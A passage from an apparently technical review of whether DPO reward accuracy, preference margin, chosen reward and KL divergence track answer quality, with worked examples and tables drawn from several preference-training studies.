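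The chosen answers' log-probability had a curved relationship with win probability as well. A quadratic fit had 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. An extra parameter always improves a fit, and checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, so these percentages overstate the evidence somewhat. But the results were similar against all five competitors, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

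This study is the hardest of the three to reproduce because its reward model, test prompts and 7B model are all private. The group chose the reward model for its first-place rank on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers. That is a reasonable choice, but a high rank there doesn't guarantee that the model can rank neighbouring checkpoints correctly.

### Zephyr: extra epochs that did no harm

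The best-known counterexample is *Zephyr* (2023), which fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback and a beta of 0.1. Accuracy on the training pairs reached 100% after one epoch of DPO. *Zephyr* interprets this as a sign of strong overfitting, but its strongest model was trained for three epochs of DPO.

| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
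|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Plus one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Plus three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The MT-Bench differences are small for a benchmark with 80 conversations. The AlpacaEval gain between one and three epochs is more convincing, at 4.5 points with a standard error of about 1.6.

These results don't support using training accuracy as a stopping signal. The first epoch of DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by only 0.4 points, which is within the noise. The larger gain came in the second and third epochs, when training accuracy had almost no room left to rise, so a developer who stopped when it reached 100% would have stopped too early.

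The comparison has some limits. The one-epoch and three-epoch models come from separate runs with their own learning-rate schedules, so the one-epoch model isn't a checkpoint from the three-epoch run. The comparison used an early version of AlpacaEval, which had a 2022 model as the opponent and didn't correct for length. GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback answers and also judged both benchmarks, so longer training may have moved the policy further towards GPT-4's preferences. *Zephyr* warns that GPT-4 favours verbose answers and models trained on its output.

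Whether overfitting was harmless also depended on the length of supervised fine-tuning. When supervised fine-tuning had lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse.

### Newer runs

#### A case where everything improved

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built from the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. DPO had two stages, a broad one of 382 steps and one of 67 steps for research with tools. Accuracy and margin increased over training, and the model's own answers were better after DPO than before.

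The group measured that quality on prompts kept out of DPO training. These covered summarisation, varied professional queries, the quality of citations in research reports, and questions about the model's identity. Depending on the task, an automatic check or a model judge gave each answer a reward. The group summarised the results with reward@k, the expected best reward among $k$ attempts at the same prompt. If three attempts receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, reward@1 is their average, 0.5. Reward@2 is the average of the higher reward in each possible pair, about 0.73, and reward@3 is the highest of the three, 0.9.

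The DPO model scored higher than its starting point on every group of tasks and at every $k$ tested. The gains at larger $k$ suggest that the model did not merely become more consistent, because a model whose attempts were all alike might improve at $k=1$ but fall behind at larger values.

This is good evidence that accuracy, margin and answer quality can all improve in a large current model. But the comparison has only a starting point and an end point, so we can't tell whether the three moved together throughout the run. The reward could have peaked halfway through the second stage and still ended above its initial value.

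The training also differed from standard DPO in ways that may have helped its metrics track answer quality. The loss divided rewards by answer length and included a supervised term that kept the chosen answers likely. The second stage used a lower learning rate and a stronger pull towards the reference model. Chen, Parker and colleagues also chose the first stage's data mixture by training candidate models and scoring their output on a range of tasks, which tends to select runs where training metrics and answer quality agree.

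Even so, the first stage lowered scores by about 3% for coding and for writing, while raising them by about 9% for multilingual tasks and 5% for reasoning. A single accuracy curve would not have shown which skills were getting worse.

#### Failures at a high margin

Other recent work is closer to the 2024 findings. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* compared 16 DPO configurations with different betas, learning rates and numbers of steps on tau2-bench, which simulates customer-service work. One configuration improved the agent's results on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another overfitted so badly that its banking score fell to 0.01, and a third lost much of its earlier skill with airline and retail tasks. The margin can be high even when a model has lost skills in this way.

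Yuan's experiment with Qwen3.5-4B is another case in which performance on a task got worse while the margin grew.

#### Margins measured on fresh answers

The margin can behave differently when the pairs come from the current policy. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes an on-policy DPO run that logged the two rewards, the margin and the accuracy on newly generated pairs. The margin widened, then dropped sharply. The developers kept the checkpoint with the widest margin to avoid a later collapse into near-identical answers.

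With standard DPO, choosing the checkpoint with the widest margin would usually mean choosing one near the end of training, because the margin on a fixed set of pairs tends to keep growing. In the on-policy version the margin does peak, but the four logged metrics don't include win rate, so they can't show that the checkpoint with the widest margin gave the best answers.

### How the results fit together

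#### Different metrics under similar names

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. *Zephyr* reports 100% accuracy on training pairs, which the policy had most likely memorised. Rafailov and colleagues used reward accuracy on held-out prompts, Chen and colleagues used ranking accuracy, and Shi and colleagues used a per-token gap. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, it can't track any later change in the win rate.

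Accuracy and margin don't always line up either. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared several DPO variants on Llama-3.2-3B. The variant with the highest accuracy on test pairs beat the nearest baseline by about 8 points, but another variant's margins better matched the differences between the two answers' UltraFeedback scores.

#### Distance from the reference model

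The lack of correlation in one study and the change of direction in another can both come from the same hump. Take five checkpoints of an imaginary run:

| Checkpoint | Reward accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 69% | 57% |
| 5 | 70% | 51% |

Accuracy's usefulness as a signal depends on how far the run has gone, which the accuracy curve doesn't show. The correlation between accuracy and win rate is 0.98 over the first three checkpoints, −0.93 over the last three, and 0.11 over all five. Testing only the early checkpoints would therefore overstate how useful accuracy is, while using all five would obscure how closely it tracked win rate early on.

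If a run stops before win rate peaks, accuracy and margin should therefore appear to track win rate. This may have happened with Thomson, but its before-and-after comparison can't confirm it.

#### Training settings

The amount of data is a poor measure of how far a run has gone. The table compares when win rates began to fall.

| Study | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Pairs seen before the decline |
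|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, loose KL limits | 0.0000005 | 128 | About 23,000 |
| Shi and colleagues, large gaps | 0.000005 or 0.00001 | 32 | About 32,000 |
| *Zephyr* | 0.0000005 | 32 | No decline by about 190,000 |

The last two studies both used UltraFeedback for training, but Shi and colleagues used a learning rate 10 to 20 times higher. That could explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, though the models and judges also differed.

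Beta is a more likely reason than learning rate for the early peaks in the Pythia runs, because those peaks came in runs with loose limits on KL divergence. Learning rate doesn't explain them, since the Pythia runs had the same maximum learning rate as *Zephyr* and made far fewer updates. Weaker base models may also have contributed, since the smallest Pythia model over-optimised soonest. No study has varied these factors one at a time between the two setups, so stopping after a quarter of an epoch would be a bad general rule.

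#### Pooling across runs

Pooling checkpoints from different models can create a correlation between accuracy and win rate that is useless for early stopping. Suppose every 1B checkpoint has an accuracy near 60% and a win rate near 30%, and every 6.9B checkpoint has an accuracy near 68% and a win rate near 55%. A plot of all the checkpoints would show a strong relationship. It would help someone choose between the two models, but it wouldn't help them decide which checkpoint of the larger model to keep. The IPO results of Rafailov and colleagues had a milder form of this problem.

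Even within one model size, the results pool seven values of beta, and two policies with the same accuracy can be at very different distances from the reference model. The weak correlations in that study are therefore better evidence about choosing between configurations than about choosing between checkpoints of one run.

The most direct evidence from checkpoints of a single run comes from Chen and colleagues' Pythia 2.8B run, the win-rate curves in the other two 2024 studies, and the HH-RLHF run in which Park and colleagues saw the win rate peak within the first 10% of an epoch. These runs show that the win rate can peak early, but few of the studies plot reward accuracy, margin and win rate at the same checkpoints. A developer can make this comparison for a new model by judging answers from five or six saved checkpoints of one run and plotting all three measures together.

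## Why accuracy can rise while the answers get worse

Reward accuracy and preference margin can keep rising while training shifts probability to answers worse than either one in the pair.

### One prompt with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The dataset contains a chosen answer of quality 1 and a rejected answer of quality 0.5. The third answer has quality 0 and isn't in the dataset. The table shows a policy at two checkpoints, with beta at 0.1.

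| | Start | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the rejected answer | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Probability of the third answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.899 |
| Margin divided by beta | 0 | 1.10 | 4.61 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.489 |
| Reward accuracy | (tie) | 100% | 100% |
| Expected quality | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.10 |

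Expected quality is the average quality of the answers the policy would write. At checkpoint 1 it is 0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.525. The starting policy is the reference model, and it makes the chosen and rejected answers equally likely. The margin divided by beta is therefore the log of the chosen answer's current probability over the rejected answer's, which gives log(0.45/0.15) = 1.10 and log(0.10/0.001) = 4.61.

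From checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2, the margin quadruples, the loss falls and accuracy stays perfect, but expected quality drops by about 80%. If a judge always preferred the better answer and scored identical answers as ties, checkpoint 1 would have a win rate of 54.5% against the starting policy, and checkpoint 2 would have 26.5%. The chosen answer also becomes less likely, which is a harmful form of likelihood displacement.

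A very different policy, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.009 and 0.091, has the same margin as checkpoint 2 because the chosen answer is again 100 times as likely as the rejected one. Its loss and accuracy are also the same, but its expected quality is 0.90. No metric that depends only on this pair's margin can distinguish the two policies.

### Many policies with the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues argue that any finite set of preference pairs leaves this kind of ambiguity. Let $v$ be a list with one entry for every combination of prompt and answer, where each entry is the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. For each preference pair, we subtract the rejected answer's entry from the chosen answer's entry. Let $Q$ be a matrix with one row per pair, containing 1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected answer and 0 everywhere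 else. The DPO loss then depends on the policy only through $\beta Qv$.

If a change $u$ satisfies $Qu=0$, then $v$ and $v+u$ have the same loss. Such changes are easy to find, because a dataset might have 100,000 pairs while the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. The changed list must still describe probabilities that add up to one, which is why the argument needs two conditions:

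1. Some non-zero change that affects only answers in the data leaves all the margins as they were.
2. Every prompt has at least one possible answer that is not in the data.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that if both conditions hold, the loss has infinitely many minima that give probability to answers outside the data. We can construct one from any minimum by lowering the probabilities of the answers in the data, without changing their ratios, and giving the freed probability to an answer outside the data. No pair contains that answer, so the loss stays the same.

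The second condition is almost always true. The first always holds when both answers in every pair share a prompt, because dividing the probabilities of all the listed answers to a prompt by the same number changes no margin. Rafailov and colleagues consider the first condition harder to meet, and they meet it with contradictory labels, where one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. Such labels are not needed to meet the condition, but they do give the DPO loss a minimum. With a single label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no policy minimizes it. IPO's squared loss has a minimum even with one label per pair.

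Four votes on the pair in the three-answer example would give DPO a minimum as well. Suppose three raters prefer the chosen answer, one prefers the rejected answer, and beta is 1. The mean loss is lowest when the implied probability is 75%, which is a margin of log 3, or about 1.10. Every policy that makes the chosen answer three times as likely as the rejected one achieves it:

| Chosen | Rejected | Third answer | Mean loss | Expected quality |
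|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.562 | 0.84 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.562 | 0.525 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.562 | 0.035 |

Votes comparing the third answer with either of the others would narrow these policies down to one, but no real dataset can cover every possible answer.

#### Whether training finds the bad solutions

The existence of bad minima doesn't mean that training reaches one. Suppose the policy stored a separate score for each of the three answers and converted the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The DPO gradient would raise the chosen answer's score, lower the rejected answer's score by the same amount, and leave the third score unchanged. When the margin divided by beta reached 4.61, the probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.01 and 0.12, and the expected quality would be 0.88. To reach checkpoint 2, training on the pair has to raise the third answer's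 probability relative to the chosen one's. This can happen in a language model because the same weights determine the probabilities of all the answers.

Rafailov and colleagues tested a small network with shared weights that makes three choices in a row, each from three actions, giving 27 possible sequences. They first trained it to imitate three sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of those, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three losses tended to move much of the probability to a few sequences outside the pair. One DPO run kept a substantial share on the preferred sequence, but repeats with the same settings distributed the probability differently, as one would expect if many solutions fit the preference equally well.

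The experiment uses a single pair, which deliberately exaggerates how little data preference training has. The sequences also had no quality scores, so we can't tell whether the ones that gained probability were worse.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a second mechanism but did not test it directly. One can read a DPO policy's score for a next token as an estimate of how good the answer will be if it continues with that token. That estimate depends on the estimates for all possible later tokens, including ones that no training answer contains, and when beta is small it depends mostly on the highest of them. Overestimating a single continuation could therefore make the policy favour it. This would help explain how the policy can write poor answers while the implicit reward fits the pairs well.

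### When a lower loss goes with a lower win rate

The many-minima argument is about policies with equal losses. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that one policy can have both a lower DPO loss and a lower win rate than another.

A measure of a text generator should rise with the chance that people prefer the generator's answer, and it should weight prompts, the generator's answers and competing answers by how often they occur. It can be proved that only a win rate, possibly with rescaled preference probabilities, meets both requirements. Reward accuracy fails the second because it gives every dataset pair the same weight, even if the policy would almost never write either answer.

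The DPO loss has the same problem when its pairs come from a fixed dataset, even if those pairs were sampled from the starting model. In one of Zhang and Ranganath's examples, there are three possible answers and the starting model writes only the better two, so the worst answer never enters the data, however much is collected. A policy can then rank the two better answers correctly and still write the worst one most of the time. The example is extreme because a real language model gives every answer some probability, but most answers are still far too unlikely to appear in a dataset.

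#### The mismatch with fresh pairs

Zhang and Ranganath also find a mismatch under much more favourable assumptions. Each pair has one fresh answer from the current policy and one from the reference model, preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the exact preference probabilities are known. Their example uses a beta of 1.

In that example, people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, which implies that they prefer A to C 93% of the time. The reference model writes A 10% of the time, B 50% and C 40%.

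| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 60% | 56% |
| Probability of B | 7% | 43% |
| Probability of C | 33% | 1% |
| DPO loss | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| KL divergence | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Policy 2 has a higher loss than Policy 1 but also a higher win rate. It is also slightly closer to the reference model, so the KL penalty in the original RLHF objective is not a reason to prefer Policy 1.

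Much of the reason is how the two policies treat B and C. Policy 2's rewards imply that people prefer B to C 97% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Policy 1's rewards imply 15%, which gets the preference backwards. Yet the loss on this pair is 1.44 for Policy 2 and only 1.22 for Policy 1, because the DPO loss heavily penalizes overconfidence. The win rate has no such penalty, and moving probability from C to B always raises it.

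Choosing by reward accuracy would have selected the better policy here, since Policy 2 ranks all three pairs correctly and Policy 1 gets B and C wrong. But it fails for other policies in the same setting. A policy that generates A, B and C with probabilities of 12%, 49% and 39% also ranks all three pairs correctly, but it has barely moved from the reference model and its win rate is only 50.8%.

The win rates in Zhang and Ranganath's example differ by only 1.5 points, and a counterexample can't show how often the mismatch occurs in real training. With complete data and perfect optimisation, the DPO solution would still be the best policy for the KL-penalised objective. The mismatch affects policies that have not reached that solution, which in practice includes every checkpoint.

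For comparison, Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B with objectives built directly from the win rate plus a KL penalty. Across 72 settings, a lower training loss was clearly associated with a higher test win rate. But the win rates ranged from 34% to 70%, so a loss that tracks the win rate better doesn't ensure that training succeeds.

### Recognising good answers and writing them

A model can rank answers almost perfectly and still be unable to write a correct one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The researchers trained Pythia 1B on pairs in which the chosen answer was a valid route and the rejected one was not. On new networks,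 the model's implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time. Yet the model generated no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

Their theory explains how this can happen. For the implicit reward to put every correct answer at least a margin $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the total probability of correct answers need not grow by more than a factor of

$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

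With a margin of 1 and a beta of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the starting model has a one in a trillion chance of writing a correct answer, the trained policy could rank every pair correctly and still answer correctly only about once in 45 million attempts.

#### Fixed pairs against fresh pairs

On more ordinary tasks, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared offline training, which uses fixed pairs, with online training, which uses pairs the policy generates as it learns (*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*). They used the IPO loss for both and expected similar results with DPO.

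The experiment simulated human raters with a model of 11 billion parameters, which learned from real preference data, then relabelled that data and served as the final judge. The offline policies trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then labelled the policy's new answers. Both methods therefore started from the same information about the judge's preferences. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters, and the tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

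The offline policies were better at classifying the dataset pairs, but the online policies wrote better answers. The offline policies' reward accuracy rose from chance to between 60% and 70%, while the online policies' accuracy stayed at around 50% or slightly below. Each accuracy figure comes from 256 pairs, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points, too small to explain the difference. The online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence, and their best win rates were higher on all four tasks. Among the offline policies, accuracy and win rate had little correlation.

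Tang and colleagues warn against inferring from a plot of all the policies that higher accuracy causes worse answers, because online training isn't meant to classify any fixed set of pairs. As the policy improves, it generates different answers, so its training pairs change too. The choice between fixed and fresh pairs affects both accuracy and answer quality, so comparing the two methods doesn't show what would happen if one raised a single policy's accuracy.

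The gap in win rate shrank only slowly as the policies got larger, and it was still present at 11 billion parameters in the tasks with clear results. The policies were all older T5 models, and the judge was a model trained for the experiment, so the gap may be a different size for current chatbots.

### How well the implicit reward generalises

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how well the implicit reward ranks other answers. The most important of these are the answers the policy now writes. Several studies have compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, a language model with an extra output that scores each answer.

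Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit reward models and DPO's implicit ones on the same pairs, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower. The implicit reward also did worse when the prompts came from the same source but Llama 3 8B had written the answers. During a DPO run, the policy's answers similarly drift away from those in the dataset.

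Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) found in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than a separately trained reward model, even on validation pairs from the Reddit summary dataset they trained on. This held for all three sizes of Pythia they tried, each with four random seeds. Both kinds of model were trained on the same data in the same order, with the same learning rate. The result may differ from Lin and colleagues' because the validation summaries came from 241 different pairings of models or other sources, compared with 47 in the training set.

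Huang and colleagues suspect three causes, which they did not test separately:

- The explicit model's loss applies only to the score at the end of the answer, while the DPO loss involves every token.
- The DPO loss includes beta, which the explicit model's loss does not.
- An explicit model can change its score a lot by adjusting one output layer. A DPO policy has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

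#### Why wording matters so much

Razin and colleagues give a more precise explanation, which is that the implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens of an answer. An explicit model summarises the prompt and answer as one internal vector $h$ and computes the reward from that vector. If training changes only the final output layer, then one update on a preference pair changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$ in proportion to

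$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_c}-h_{y_r}\rangle$$

An answer gains reward if its vector is more similar to the chosen answer's vector than to the rejected answer's. These vectors tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer usually gains reward too.

For the implicit reward, the corresponding expression compares every token of the new answer with every token of the training pair. Matching tokens contribute in the expected direction, but different tokens can contribute in the opposite direction, especially if each would have been plausible in the other's place. For example, an update that makes "agree" more likely at some point in a sentence may take probability from "concur", so an answer that uses "concur" can lose reward even though it means the same thing.

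The effect is clearest for one-token answers. The normalizing term cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities, so the update changes only the output weights of the chosen and rejected tokens. Two tokens that never appear in the training data therefore keep the same relative reward however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this simplified setting, the implicit reward's accuracy on such tokens stays at 50% (counting ties as half), while an explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the internal vectors are informative enough.

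Another experiment tested longer answers, this time with all the weights trained. The models were asked whether they agreed with a statement, and the chosen answers expressed agreement. On the original wording, both the explicit and implicit rewards were 100% accurate. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models stayed at 100%, but the implicit rewards fell to about 2%. That is far below chance, so training had pushed the rewards of the paraphrases in the wrong direction. With only four chosen and four rejected answers, little in the training data required the models to learn anything beyond the wording.

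Results on real datasets were less extreme. The table shows average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
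| RewardMATH | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues found that, after training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was about 10 points more accurate than an explicit reward model on mathematics and code. They leave the explanation to future work. Lin and colleagues found the implicit reward consistently less accurate on unfamiliar data, but their datasets were mostly chat and summarisation, where a change of wording may matter more than a change of subject.

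The weakness with new wording is the more relevant result for someone watching a DPO run. As the policy's style changes, its answers probably look more like paraphrases of the training answers than like answers on a new subject. Held-out pairs keep the dataset's wording, so accuracy on them could stay high while the implicit reward gets worse at ranking the policy's own answers.

### Whether fresh pairs restore the link

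If fixed pairs are the problem, an obvious remedy is to sample new pairs from the current policy and use them either to compute reward accuracy or to train the policy.

#### Measuring accuracy on fresh pairs

In the three-answer example, measuring accuracy on fresh pairs would reveal the problem. If we sample two answers at a time from the policy and discard pairs of identical answers, the implicit reward ranks 80% of the remaining pairs correctly at checkpoint 1 but only 0.1% at checkpoint 2. Accuracy falls because nearly every pair at checkpoint 2 contains the poor third answer, which now has the highest implicit reward.

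Tang and colleagues measured how accurately each policy ranked pairs of its own answers. Accuracy was never significantly better than chance during training, even for the online policies, whose answers had improved a lot. An ideal policy would rank its own answers perfectly if preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, so all of these policies were probably far from ideal. Because this accuracy stays near 50% while the win rate rises and then falls, it doesn't help in choosing a checkpoint.

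This finding comes from small models trained with IPO, and DPO policies might do better. Margins on fresh pairs may also be more informative than accuracy, but *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* logged no win rate to check them against in its on-policy run.

Fresh pairs also need labels. To compute reward accuracy on them, a developer has to generate two answers per prompt and have a judge compare them. A win rate against saved answers takes the same number of comparisons but only one new answer per prompt, so reward accuracy on fresh pairs takes more work than the win rate it is meant to stand in for.

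#### Training on fresh pairs

Fresh pairs are more clearly useful for training. To find out which of their properties matters, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. After thorough shuffling, they were little better than the ordinary dataset on most tasks, though they came close to online training on general chat. Light shuffling did no harm. So the policy usually has to train on each pair at roughly the time when it would write such answers itself.

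Offline training barely improved on the supervised model when both answers in each pair came from a policy that had finished online training, even though those answers were very good. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the starting policy. This suggests that a dataset sampled from the starting model is a reasonable choice for a short DPO run, but becomes less useful as the policy moves away from that model.

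The quality of the labels matters too. Lin and colleagues ran two extra rounds of DPO on a Gemma 2B model, each time generating new answers and using a reward to label them. The first DPO stage had given the model a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. The extra rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the policy's own implicit reward. The gap is modest for a benchmark with 805 prompts, but it fits their finding that the implicit reward is less reliable on new answers.

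But training on fresh pairs doesn't make accuracy on the original dataset more reliable. A developer who used that accuracy to choose between Tang and colleagues' two methods would have picked the worse one.

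## Other signals for deciding when to stop

Reward accuracy and preference margin depend only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers in the dataset. Other measurements can show things this gap doesn't, such as whether the chosen answer has become less likely, how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and whether it has lost earlier abilities. Some take much more compute than others.

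| Signal | Extra work for each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Chosen reward | None on training pairs, one scoring pass on held-out pairs |
| KL divergence | Generating answers and scoring them with both models |
| Entropy and total probability of the likeliest tokens | Generating answers |
| Benchmark accuracy | Answering a set of test questions |
| Task success | Running whole tasks, including any tools |

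### Chosen reward

A negative chosen reward is a sign of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answers become less likely on average.

The main evidence for using it to pick a checkpoint comes from *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, a June 2026 study of a customer-service agent built on Qwen3.5-9B. The researcher took successful and failed attempts at the same task and found the turn where they diverged. The action from the successful attempt became the chosen answer, and the action from the failed one became the rejected answer. This gave 161 pairs, which went into 16 DPO configurations. The paper gives training metrics for three of them:

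| Beta | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Reward accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Better at airline, retail and banking tasks |
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.000008 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Lost earlier skill at airline and retail tasks |

Selecting for the largest margin or the highest accuracy would have led to the third configuration. According to the paper, across all 16 configurations, those with a positive chosen reward improved task reward, and those with a negative chosen reward lost earlier skills.

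The first two rows differ only in the number of steps, so they come closest to a test of early stopping. With 8 pairs per step, 100 steps is about five passes through the data and 150 steps is more than seven, which is a lot of repetition for such a small dataset.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The agent's banking score fell from 0.058 before DPO to 0.01, which is roughly a drop from six solved tasks to one, out of 97. The researcher drew the pairs from the same tasks used for evaluation and reported no error bars. The chosen reward of +0.03 is so close to zero that a different sample of pairs might have changed its sign.

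#### Why answers can improve while the chosen reward falls

*Suan* (2026) and *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) also link falling probabilities for chosen answers to worse output. But in the summarisation runs of Rafailov and colleagues, the win rate first rose as the held-out chosen reward fell, and dropped only after that reward had fallen further. They conclude that some decrease in the chosen reward isn't necessarily a problem and is even needed for improvement under the standard training recipe.

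Their explanation starts from how developers prepare the reference model. They usually fine-tune it on the chosen answers before DPO, so those answers resemble a sample of what the reference model would write. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

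A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and turns negative as soon as the policy changes, whether the change is good or bad. Stopping such a run when the chosen reward became negative would end it almost immediately.

The agent study selected its chosen answers differently, which could explain much of the conflict. Suppose the reference model picks the right tool half the time, and training raises this to 80%. The log-probability of the right choice rises by log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and that of the wrong choice falls by 0.92. The average change across the chosen answers, which determines the sign of the chosen reward, is −0.22 if those answers are a typical sample of the reference model's actions and +0.47 if they include only successful ones.

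The chosen answers may also come from another source. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a chosen answer isn't necessarily better than what the model already writes. When a strong model trains on pairs from weaker ones, it may be right for both answers to become less likely.

How much it matters that a chosen answer loses probability probably depends on the task. A post has many good summaries, so the probability that one of them loses can go to others just as good. A tool call may have only one correct form, in which case any probability it loses goes to incorrect ones. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that models that gave the chosen answers a higher probability scored better on two sets of factual questions, while models that gave them a slightly lower probability produced more varied output and better open-ended answers.

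How far an answer's probability falls matters as well. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with a very low beta of 0.01 and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with the starting model's. They also trained with SquaredPO, a DPO variant that makes it harder for an answer's probability to keep falling.

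| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Chosen answers lost probability under both DPO and SquaredPO, but much less under SquaredPO. The size of the chosen reward could therefore separate the harmful runs from the harmless ones, but its sign couldn't. With DPO, over 99% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, so waiting for the chosen reward to recover wouldn't have helped. The two methods use different losses, though, so the smaller fall may not be the only reason SquaredPO's win rate was steadier.

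No study has varied data source, task and size of the fall in chosen reward separately, but the data source most likely explains why the sign of the chosen reward was informative for the agent but not for summarisation. For a new run, a developer should first ask whether a better policy would make the chosen answers more likely. If those answers are the model's own verified successes, a negative chosen reward is a serious warning. If they are text the model was already fine-tuned on, some decline is expected.

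A steady chosen reward doesn't guarantee that a checkpoint is good, either. In Yuan's experiment on financial filings, it stayed near zero while accuracy on one task fell by 30 points. Developers can also keep the chosen reward from falling by changing the loss, but its sign then partly reflects the choice of loss. *DPO-Shift* makes such a change, and its models have a smaller margin but beat standard DPO's in win-rate tests.

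### KL divergence

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible answer, so developers estimate it by sampling answers from the policy and averaging each answer's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. If three answers have differences of 12, 5 and −2, the estimate is 5. The estimate can be negative by chance, although the true value never is. The answers need to come from the policy's unmodified distribution, at a temperature of 1. Win-rate tests often use a lower temperature, so reusing their answers would bias the estimate.

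#### How precise the estimates are

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) compared several estimators on a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. With one answer to each of 512 prompts, the simple average gave a KL divergence of 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Ten answers per prompt reduced the standard deviation to 0.05. A few hundred answers can therefore give a precise estimate, at least for short texts from a small model.

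Their own method uses the same sampled answers, but at each position in an answer it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions, then adds up the results. The estimate is never negative, and its standard deviation was 0.11 with one answer per prompt. The method needs no extra runs of either model, but it requires the complete next-token distributions rather than just the probability of the sampled token.

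A popular alternative in RLHF software did much worse. For each answer, it adds the following correction to the difference in log-probability:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}-1$$

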